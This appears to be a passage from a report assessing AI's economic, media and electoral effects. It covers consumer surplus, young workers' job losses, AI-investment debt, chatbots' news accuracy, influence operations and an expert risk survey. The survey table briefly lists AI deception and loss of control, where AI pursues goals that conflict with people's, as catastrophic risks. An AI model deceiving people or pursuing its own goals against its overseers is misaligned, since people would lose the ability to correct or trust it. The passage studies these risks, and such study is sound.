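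Slow harm is even harder to detect, because doing so requires a comparison group that goes without AI for years. Liu's participants performed worse within minutes, but nobody knows whether such declines add up over a school career or disappear with the next lesson. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the difficulty as a gap between two kinds of evidence. Trials can show whether people acquire a skill, but only in small groups, while AI companies' usage records cover millions of people but don't show what they could do without the software.

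Comparison groups are also becoming harder to keep. Alibaba gave its agent to all the workers the day after the trial ended, and METR found it harder than before to recruit and keep programmers who would do half their tasks without AI. Governments could preserve some comparisons by staggering the introduction of AI to clinics and whole towns, as suggested earlier for schools, and choosing the order by lot. Following the towns for several years would capture effects on a local labour market or a regional newspaper, but not on a national government or currency, because each country has only one.

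## What economic records show so far

Researchers can't randomly assign AI to half of a national economy, so evidence about whole economies has to come from surveys, payrolls and tax registers. These cover far more people than any trial, but AI spread while interest rates were rising, remote work was becoming normal and employers were still recovering from the pandemic, so it is difficult to separate the effects of AI from the effects of these other changes.

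### What people would accept to give up AI

Economists estimate the consumer surplus from chatbots by asking users how much money they would want to go without them. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each price gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access.

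That average was $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, it comes to $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in the earlier survey. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, a little over half a per cent of American output. Collis and Brynjolfsson's first estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024, when four leading companies earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States.

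A typical user gains much less from AI than the average of $124.50 a month. In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11. If everyone valued it at that level, the annual total would be $16 billion. But 12% refused even $500. The calculation counts them at $500 each, which contributes about $60 to the average. Some of them may value AI at more than that, so the true total could be higher.

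Nobody in the survey had to give up a chatbot, and people generally demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. For example, in a New York Fed survey from November 2025, described on the bank's blog Liberty Street Economics, workers whose employers offered no AI training would give up 11.4% of their salary, on average, for an identical job with extensive training. Those who already had training wanted 24.2% more pay to do without it. Some of that difference may arise because people who value training choose employers that provide it.

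Respondents to the chatbot survey also have to imagine giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A student might refuse $100 to stop using a chatbot mainly for fear of falling behind classmates who still have one, and would lose less if the whole class stopped. Brynjolfsson and Collis's team acknowledge that their figure omits companies' profits and effects on other people, such as a loss of expertise.

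The recent change is more useful than the total for a marginal comparison. All the growth between March and July 2026 came from new users. The average valuation fell slightly even though AI models kept improving, possibly because new users value AI less than early ones did. Still, the surveys show little evidence that the latest models had made AI much more valuable to ordinary people.

By the earlier estimate, removing a 1% chance of a permanent 30% fall in consumption would be worth nearly $70 billion a year to Americans. At that rate, the whole $183 billion surplus is worth about as much as removing a 2% to 3% chance of such a fall. No government faces exactly that choice, and the surplus leaves out most gains to business. Even so, a fairly small risk of lasting economic damage could outweigh a benefit this large.

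### Time saved and national productivity

The national survey in May 2026 estimated that AI saved 2.2% of working hours. If employees used all that time as productively as the rest of their working hours, output per hour would be about 2.2% higher than without AI. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, that gain would add roughly 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

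American output per hour has grown by about 2.8% a year since 2023, according to figures from the economist Jason Furman cited in *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*, published by the news aggregator Particle.news. In the decade and a half before the pandemic, it grew by roughly 1.5% a year. On these numbers, time saved by AI could explain at most about half of the acceleration. Output per hour also rises when companies invest in equipment, or when they stop hiring but keep selling as much as before, whether or not they use AI.

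Fast growth now also doesn't show that growth will stay fast. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three earlier inventions. The light bulb made people more productive, but growth slowed again once everyone had one. The electric dynamo and the microscope affected growth for much longer, because the dynamo led to a long series of further inventions and the microscope improved research itself. A few years of fast growth would be consistent with any of these three patterns.

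### Young workers in American payrolls

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The break-even rate, which is the number of new jobs needed to keep unemployment steady, may now be close to zero (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Welcome to the new zero’*). Unemployment can therefore be low even when the labour market is very hard to enter.

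Unemployment has not risen faster in the jobs that AI could most easily affect. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, found that since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

The main evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

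Total employment in these firms rose by about 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if their numbers had grown as they did in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

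The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because more of them left or were dismissed. Base pay followed a similar trend in exposed and other jobs, although the data exclude bonuses and shares. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users of Anthropic's Claude tend to hand over whole tasks, rather than in those where they mostly use it to support their own work.

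Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the occupations most and least exposed to AI and found a gap of 18 percentage points for young workers. Several other changes could have produced this gap, so the researchers tested how much of it those changes could explain.

| Factor taken into account | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
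| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
| All three together | 8 |

Adjusting for education makes the most difference, but the adjustment is hard to interpret. It removes part of AI's own effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge taught at university, but it is right if employers turned against recent graduates because the pandemic had damaged their schooling. The nine-point gap that remains after the adjustment is only weakly distinguishable from zero. In a larger set of firms, the gap shrinks to six points and could easily be chance.

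Part of the fall also reverses an earlier boom. Exposed jobs did unusually well in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young workers' employment in them had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen about 30 points, about 17 more than it gained. This further decline continued after interest rates peaked, which makes a simple return to normal a less likely explanation.

A more serious doubt is whether the payroll firms represent the country. In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources give similar figures for professional services, information and finance, at about 21 and 23 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. ADP's sample over-represents large firms, so it may miss young people who found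 work at smaller ones. The government also changed how it weights its survey. The 19% figure should not be applied to all young Americans, but a large fall in entry-level office jobs looks real.

### What happened inside Danish workplaces

The American records show which jobs could use AI but not which firms do, while Danish data cover both. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, covering 11 AI-exposed occupations such as accountant, software developer and teacher. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

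Workers who used AI chatbots and whose employers encouraged it earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT was released. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's pay changed after the release, a method called difference-in-differences. They found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect above 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

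Employment of young workers had also fallen in several Danish occupations exposed to AI, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Even on the least favourable reading of the data, the workplaces that encouraged it could explain only about a quarter of the fall in young workers' share of jobs.

The work itself did change. Where employers promoted AI, about one user in six had taken on new tasks, and over a third of the new AI-related work was checking the software's output or its compliance with rules. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot at work reported extra work because of AI, mostly from pupils' use of it. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, which helps explain why large time savings in trials haven't led to higher pay.

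The one encouraging result was that AI users were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. AI may have helped them learn an unfamiliar job, but ambitious people may also be more likely to try a chatbot and to look for better work.

### Why the studies give different answers

The American and Danish studies look contradictory, but they compare different things.

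| Source | Records end | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Young workers in more and less exposed jobs | A 19% shortfall in exposed jobs |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Workplaces that do and don't encourage chatbots | No difference in young workers' share of jobs |
| SIEPR | 2026 | Unemployment in the most and least exposed jobs, all ages | A similar rise in both |

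The Danish records end before companies began using AI agents widely, which explains some of the difference but not all of it, because the American gap was already large by 2024.

Suppose every bank expects AI to do its junior analysts' work within two years and stops recruiting graduates now. A comparison of occupations would show the fall in hiring, but a comparison of banks that use chatbots with banks that don't would show no difference, because both groups had stopped recruiting. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this limitation but argue that effects on non-users are probably small, partly because 99.5% of them said AI had not affected their pay. This is good evidence about people with jobs, but it is little help in measuring the effect on graduates whom nobody hired.

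But if banks stopped recruiting because they feared a recession, both comparisons would give the same results. The Danish study therefore weakens the claim that firms are already replacing beginners with chatbots, but it does not rule out that firms are hiring less because of what they expect from AI.

Employers' stated reasons for layoffs don't establish how many jobs AI has eliminated. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reports that American employers blamed AI for 17,375 job cuts in the first nine months of 2025, a small number in such a large economy. In the first quarter of 2026, technology companies alone announced 81,747 layoffs, and nearly half cited AI, according to Particle.news. These figures may overstate AI's effect, since a manager who hired too many people has a reason to blame AI instead. But layoff counts also miss reduced hiring, which is where the payroll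 study finds the harm.

Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations was shifting about as it had when personal computers and the internet arrived, according to Axios. Using data up to March 2026, they still found no statistically significant fall in employment in the sectors most exposed to AI. AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, though it is unclear by how much, and there is no good evidence that it has reduced employment overall.

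### Debt and the investment boom

AI could also damage an economy by disappointing investors. Companies are spending heavily on data centres, which house the computers that run AI models. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that this spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years. About half would come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. Two months earlier the Bank had warned that the shares of AI companies looked expensive and that the risk of a sharp fall had grown.

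Debt makes a fall in value more dangerous because it spreads the losses to lenders. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, of which its owners provide $3 billion and lenders $7 billion. If its value falls by 20%, the owners lose two-thirds of their money and the lenders can still recover theirs. If it falls by half, the owners lose everything and the lenders lose $2 billion, or 29% of what they lent. A bank with a tenth of its loans in such projects would then lose nearly 3% of its lending. If its capital, which absorbs losses, were equal to 10% of its loans, it would lose almost a third of that capital. It might then refuse loans to businesses that have nothing to do with AI, such as bakeries and builders.

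Such a fall could happen without superintelligence or mass unemployment, if customers paid less than expected or new chips made old ones obsolete before the loans were repaid. Cheaper AI could also help users while hurting lenders. The surplus surveys show the same tension, since people get a great deal of value from chatbots without paying for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI at about $14 billion in 2025, less than a tenth of the surplus they estimated for American users alone. Businesses pay much more, but repaying the debts still depends on turning the value into revenue.

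Past crashes suggest that the economic damage depends heavily on who bears the losses. When internet shares collapsed after 2000, American unemployment rose from about 4% to just over 6%. After the housing crash it reached 10%, because banks and households had borrowed against homes and the losses severely reduced lending. An AI crash would probably resemble the internet crash if shareholders bore most of the losses, but could be more like the housing crash if banks, insurers and pension funds had lent heavily.

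Employment already depends partly on AI investment. Rainey notes that this investment helped American manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November 2026, while the economy as a whole lost jobs. If it stopped, some of the new manufacturing jobs would disappear. Models and data centres would survive a crash, as fibre-optic cables did after 2000, but companies short of money might withdraw free access to AI, so people who lost their jobs could also lose some of its benefits.

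### Why calm averages give little warning

A large change in a small group may barely affect an average. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and just over half of them were in the exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall among those in exposed jobs amounts to little more than 1% of all jobs in the sample, which growth elsewhere can easily offset.

Employment can also stay steady until AI can do the last part of a job. A legal assistant's work, for example, might consist of ten equal tasks. If AI takes over nine, the assistant can spend all day on the tenth and handle ten times as many cases. If lower prices attract enough new clients, the firm will keep all its assistants. Employment records would then show no job losses through nine improvements in the software, and the next improvement could eliminate the job. Real changes would usually be more gradual, since firms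 adopt software at different times and some tasks legally require a person. But steady employment through the earlier improvements is still poor evidence about the effect of the last one.

Today's records also cover only the AI of the past few years. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek note in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that leading laboratories and researchers increasingly expect AI to match people at almost all mental work within about a decade. Danish clerks' experience with the chatbots of 2024 can't show how AI that capable would affect wages.

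The lack of disruption in economic records so far is evidence against the fastest predictions. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. American unemployment was 4.0% in late 2026, which makes the early end of that timeline look wrong, though the period he gave runs to 2030.

A recession would be a harder test of AI's effect on jobs. In Rainey's report, the economist Heather Long describes the American labour market as "low hire, low fire". Firms that are reluctant to dismiss people while business is steady may have to do so when sales fall, and can then decide whether to replace them with software. The most useful early signs would therefore be changes in which workers are affected and how.

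| Record | Latest American evidence | A worrying change |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the workers affected | Mainly 22 to 25 | A clear gap among people over 30 |
| How employers cut staff | They hire fewer beginners | They dismiss more people in exposed jobs than elsewhere |
| Pay | Similar trends in exposed and other jobs | Falling pay for new recruits in exposed jobs |
| Unemployment | A similar rise in exposed and other jobs | A faster rise in exposed jobs |

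Some of these may already be appearing. In one version of the payroll analysis, workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed jobs had fallen seven points behind, but adjusting for education removed almost all of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite tentative evidence from California that exposed workers with degrees were losing their jobs at a higher rate. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the payroll figures every month in its *Canaries Dashboard*, so a spread to older workers should show up fairly quickly.

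The financial signs to watch are the interest rates that lenders charge AI companies compared with other borrowers, the rental price of older chips, and how often companies borrow to repay earlier loans. Share prices alone are less useful because they can stay high until shortly before a crash.

### Disruption and destabilisation

The shortage of first jobs is a serious disruption for the people affected, but experienced workers in the same occupations have kept their jobs, and young people have found more work in occupations less exposed to AI. American wages rose by 3% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose by 3.7%. That loss of purchasing power hurt far more people, but nothing in these records links it to AI. The debt behind the investment boom is a vulnerability, but it has not so far done the harm it could.

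None of this meets the definition of destabilisation, which requires hard-to-repair damage to a whole economy. The fall in hiring could come closest if it lasted. People who start their careers in bad years tend to earn less for a long time, and professions that kept hiring fewer beginners would eventually run short of experienced staff. Helping employers to keep training places open would cost little compared with the surplus people already get from AI. It would be worth doing even if interest rates or the pandemic were the main cause of the fall in hiring.

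## What records of media and elections show so far

The volume of AI-produced material is the easiest thing to count in the media, but it is a poor measure of harm because a forged article can't mislead people who never open it.

### How much AI content people see

The best figures on both production and audience come from music. Deezer, a French streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. But these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, which usually means that software plays a track to collect royalties. If that still holds, real listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

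Deezer helps keep the figure low by labelling AI tracks and leaving them out of its recommendations. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) attributes the small audience to such measures. A service without these measures might have a much larger audience for AI tracks. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one AI track in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users in a survey thought they had none. New tracks also compete with decades of older music, so most new songs by people go almost unheard too.

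Graphite, a search-marketing firm, estimated in October 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles on the web but only 14% of those that appeared in Google's results. Graphite relied on detection software, which makes mistakes, and people also find articles without using Google. Meta said that AI content about politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around the main elections of 2024. That figure counts items, not views, and fact-checkers see only some of what circulates. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found in 2025 that, among posts that X users had flagged as misleading, those made with AI came from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral than the rest.

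Even if AI-run news sites have a small share of the national audience, they can matter in one town. In November 2026 the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn investigated several local news sites it suspected AI was running. At least three journalists on one of them had bylines on stories they had not written, according to an extract published by Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Where a site like that is the only local paper, its few thousand readers have no other local coverage to check it against.

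### How accurately AI assistants report the news

AI assistants may affect more readers than AI-written articles do, because people choose to ask them. The share of people who use chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's annual survey.

The largest audit of AI assistants' accuracy on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found a significant problem, though not necessarily a false claim, in 45% of answers. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or wrong attribution, and 20% had major errors, such as invented details or outdated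 facts. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%.

The EBU found some improvement since an earlier BBC study. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Newer tests have used different questions. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026) reports that the chatbots handled the questions better than the search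 engines. But the AI summaries above search results did worse, according to Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026).

These results are compatible with the EBU's. A known falsehood is probably an easier test than breaking news, because chatbots can find rebuttals that fact-checkers have already published. Chatbots can also mislead without making a factual error. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) describes answers that got the facts right but gave conspiracy theories some legitimacy by misjudging context. Reporters Without Borders found chatbots repeating material from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

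Whether a chatbot leaves readers better informed therefore depends on what it replaces. People who ask it about a rumour instead of scrolling through search results may well gain, but those who used to read a broadcaster's own report probably get a less accurate version of it.

### Who pays for the reporting

Readers mainly gain convenience from AI answers. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Browsing records suggest that people click even less. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15% of searches that did not. They clicked a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds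 of question than others, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap.

The Reuters Institute reported in January 2026 that Google searches were sending about a third fewer readers to news sites than a year before, based on figures from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers. Lost revenue is harder to establish because few publishers disclose it. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, said in a 2025 lawsuit against Google that its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak, but it had a reason to stress its losses because it was suing for damages.

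Suppose a regional newspaper gets 40% of its visits from search and half its revenue from advertising that depends on visits. If visits from search fall by a third, total visits fall by 13% and revenue by nearly 7%. The lost revenue might be enough to pay the reporter who covers the council.

AI is not the main cause of the newspaper industry's decline. Before ChatGPT existed, American newspapers' newsroom staff had already fallen by 57% between 2008 and 2020, according to Pew. Some publishers are also recovering. The *Washington Post* told Adweek in November 2026 that it was close to breaking even after years of heavy losses. But a newspaper that has already cut half its staff is less able to absorb another fall in income, and accumulative risk is supposed to build through successive losses like these.

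Subscribers, advertisers and licence-fee payers fund investigations, and chatbots often pass on the findings to people who paid nothing. This helps a student who can't afford a subscription. But if enough subscribers decide they needn't pay either, nobody will fund new investigations, and chatbots will have no new findings to summarise.

AI companies have some reason to prevent this. A survey described by Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, found that the credibility of AI answers depends on the news brands they cite. Yahoo has become the first licensee of a scheme that pays publishers according to how much of their content an AI answer uses and whether it credits them. But if nearly a third of answers have serious sourcing problems, as the EBU's results suggest, payments based on credit will often go to the wrong publisher or to nobody.

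### Elections since 2024

According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts expected the 2024 American presidential election to be the "first AI election". Reviews of that year found much less than experts had feared. Britain's Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections together. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. They thought people could have made equally misleading versions of the other half cheaply without AI.

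By 2026 AI had become an ordinary campaign tool in the United States. Groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck. That implies 2024 spending of at most about $62,000. The $187 million is under 2% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had projected for all political advertising in the cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the ads. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI, partly because disclosure laws differ from state to state.

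James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was among the main targets of AI-generated political ads. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, describes how a conservative non-profit group's ads distorted his words and positions. Talarico won, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concludes that the ads did not work.

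The result alone can't establish that. Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Comparing places that had many ads with places that had few would also mislead, because campaigns spend most where they expect a close race. A better test would show the ads to a random selection of voters. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), an account of a meeting of researchers just before the vote, still describes AI's effectiveness as an open question.

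The midterms are better evidence against a breakdown of the political system. In *After the Vote*, the monitoring group Open Measures found that the results raised tensions within political communities but "did not spur disruptive activity".

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a forged news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. A Russian operation used ChatGPT to produce material about Germany's 2025 election, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*. The operation supported the far-right AfD, which won 20.8% of the vote, about what polls had predicted.

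The most serious disruption of a recent European election needed little or no AI. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. Romanians voted again five months later. A covert campaign can damage an election even if nobody establishes how many votes it changed.

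### What spread in the Russian and Iranian campaigns

Early reports on covert campaigns that used AI were reassuring. In May 2024 OpenAI rated none of the campaigns it had found above the second of six levels on a scale of impact, according to The Decoder. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, told KQED that AI made material easier to produce and translate but did not solve the problem of getting people to see it.

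The two campaigns that OpenAI described in October 2026 partly solved that problem by using other people's audiences. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, and NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) give the details.

| What the operators did | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Iranian: seven invented journalists pitched articles to editors | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers |
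| Iranian: batches of comments on social media | Few likes, views or replies |
| Russian: posed as an education authority in Peru | At least one school event about Ukraine, coverage in Poland and a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament |
| Russian: fake leaked documents and audio scripts | Some spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials |

The Russian campaign relied mostly on older methods. Its operators ran a sham research centre whose local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, sometimes taking credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI traced the campaign through those reports, so the operators' use of AI also helped to expose it.

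AI mattered more to the Iranian operation. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write articles convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago. Neither NPR nor OpenAI establishes whether the articles changed any reader's mind.

### Whether the fear of misinformation is overblown

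Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that three common fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. The first is that AI will produce more misinformation, but people already ignore most of what exists because they have limited attention and most of them get their news from familiar sources. The second is that AI will make fakes more convincing, but crude ones already work on people who want to believe them, and honest publishers can use the same tools. The third is that AI will tailor messages to each person, but those messages still have to reach people, and evidence that such targeting works was thin. Simon and Altay reached a similar conclusion in 2025, after the 2024 elections.

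Earlier research supports the point about demand. Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of the American voters they followed on Twitter in 2016 accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. If a small group seeks out most of the misinformation, doubling the supply mainly gives that group more to choose from. The figures from Deezer and Graphite fit this account well, as do the Iranian comments that hardly anyone read.

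The argument that harm is limited by how much the public wants to be misled is weaker when somebody else has already gathered the audience. Readers of a magazine that publishes articles by an invented journalist did not go looking for propaganda, and viewers of a campaign ad saw it because a campaign paid for the slot. An editor or a regulator can stop both, so the harm depends on how well they check.

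The claim about personal messages is also out of date. Laboratory experiments now show that AI can persuade people well in conversation. The main remaining protection is that few people start such conversations, and it would weaken if many people began asking chatbots for political advice.

### Doubt without deception

Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts also worry that fakes will make voters doubt what is real. According to The Decoder, the simplest way to deceive people with AI is to claim that others are using it. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely said that AI had produced a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport. Reporters could easily refute the claim because thousands of people had been there. They would find it much harder to refute a candidate who denied the bribery recording imagined earlier.

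Researchers call the advantage a guilty politician gets from dismissing a true scandal as misinformation the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested for it in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who made these false claims gained support among people who had read about the scandal, but not among people who had watched a video of it. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, when convincing forged video was rare, so video may now offer less protection against such claims.

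Experiments also suggest that fakes have a broader effect on trust in news. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published an experiment in which British adults watched a forged video of Barack Obama. About one in six of those who saw a deceptive version believed it, but more than a third were unsure, and this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. In a more recent experiment, readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The exercise lowered their trust in the news, including in that newspaper, but they then visited its site 2.5% more often and were less likely to cancel their subscriptions. People who find it hard to tell what is real may rely more on a source they consider careful, which would help established newspapers if they can survive the loss of search traffic.

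National surveys are less clear. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, trust in news across the countries surveyed was 37%, the lowest since 2015. But it was 38% in 2020, before ChatGPT, then rose to 44% during the pandemic and fell back to 40% by 2025. Politics and the pandemic have evidently moved trust as much as AI has, and a three-point fall in one year can't show whether AI contributed.

Warnings about misinformation may also do some of the harm. Hoes and colleagues found that common measures against misinformation, such as fact-checks and media literacy lessons, also made people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong more sceptical of true stories. Telling voters that anything could be fake is therefore poor advice unless they also have a way to check.

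Voters can't yet rely on chatbots to tell them whether a recording, such as one of apparent bribery, is genuine. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular chatbots that year by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated pictures, audio or video, even their own.

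### What the absence of visible damage proves

Finding no damage should reassure people more if investigators were likely to notice any. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that covert AI campaigns have seriously damaged a country's politics. If investigators would notice such damage nine times out of ten, finding none lowers that chance to about 2% (0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.80)). If they would notice it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 18%.

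An annulled election or mass refusal to accept a result would be hard to miss, so their absence from the midterms is strong evidence that AI did not cause a collapse there. A shift of one percentage point could decide a close race, but nobody could detect it from the result because polls often miss by several points. Surveys can detect a slow loss of trust, but they don't identify its cause.

The campaigns that investigators find are probably not typical. OpenAI can examine only its own users, and an operator who runs a freely available model on a private computer leaves no records with any AI company. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* reports that Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned in 2024 against reading too much into the company's findings. The Iranian operation published its first known article in July 2025 and was still publishing in October 2026. More careful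 operators are probably also harder to find. A Chinese effort much larger than the Iranian one came to light partly because a user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

These gaps are not evidence of hidden damage. An undetected campaign can be as ineffective as a detected one, and a theory that treats the lack of evidence as proof of a successful plot is impossible to refute. Measuring how often fakes get through would be more useful. With publishers' consent, researchers could send editors harmless articles from invented journalists, count how many they accept, and reveal the test before anything is published. The small number of known cases would be reassuring if editors caught nine in ten of the fakes, but not if they caught one in ten, in which case publishers would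 know where to spend money on checks.

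## What the public and experts expect

Governments have no records of harms that have not happened yet, so they have to rely on opinion. Experts estimate how likely a harm is, and voters decide how much risk they will tolerate.

### What 272 specialists expect by 2030

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025. In a Delphi study, researchers ask experts the same questions several times and show them each other's answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 experts each needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial pieces of research to take part. They came from 37 countries, although 79% were in Europe or North America, and 214 completed all three rounds. Nearly half of those who described their employer worked at universities, and only nine worked at leading AI companies.

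Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, then that both take cost-effective precautions. Under the fairly low threshold described earlier, a loss of more than $100 billion would count as a catastrophe.

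| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe with no new precautions | With cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI abilities, such as deception and hacking | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Loss of control (AI pursues goals that conflict with people's) | About 17% | 9% |
| A race between companies or states | 16.6% | 7% |
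| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 10% or less |
| Inequality and unemployment | Over 11% | 11% |

The experts also gave some weight to lesser harms. Ranked by average severity across all five levels, concentration of power came fourth of the 24 risks and false information fifth, while loss of control and unemployment were outside the top five. When the experts each named their three greatest worries, 23.5% chose concentration of power and 22.1% chose deliberate disinformation and influence campaigns, which the study treats separately from accidental falsehoods.

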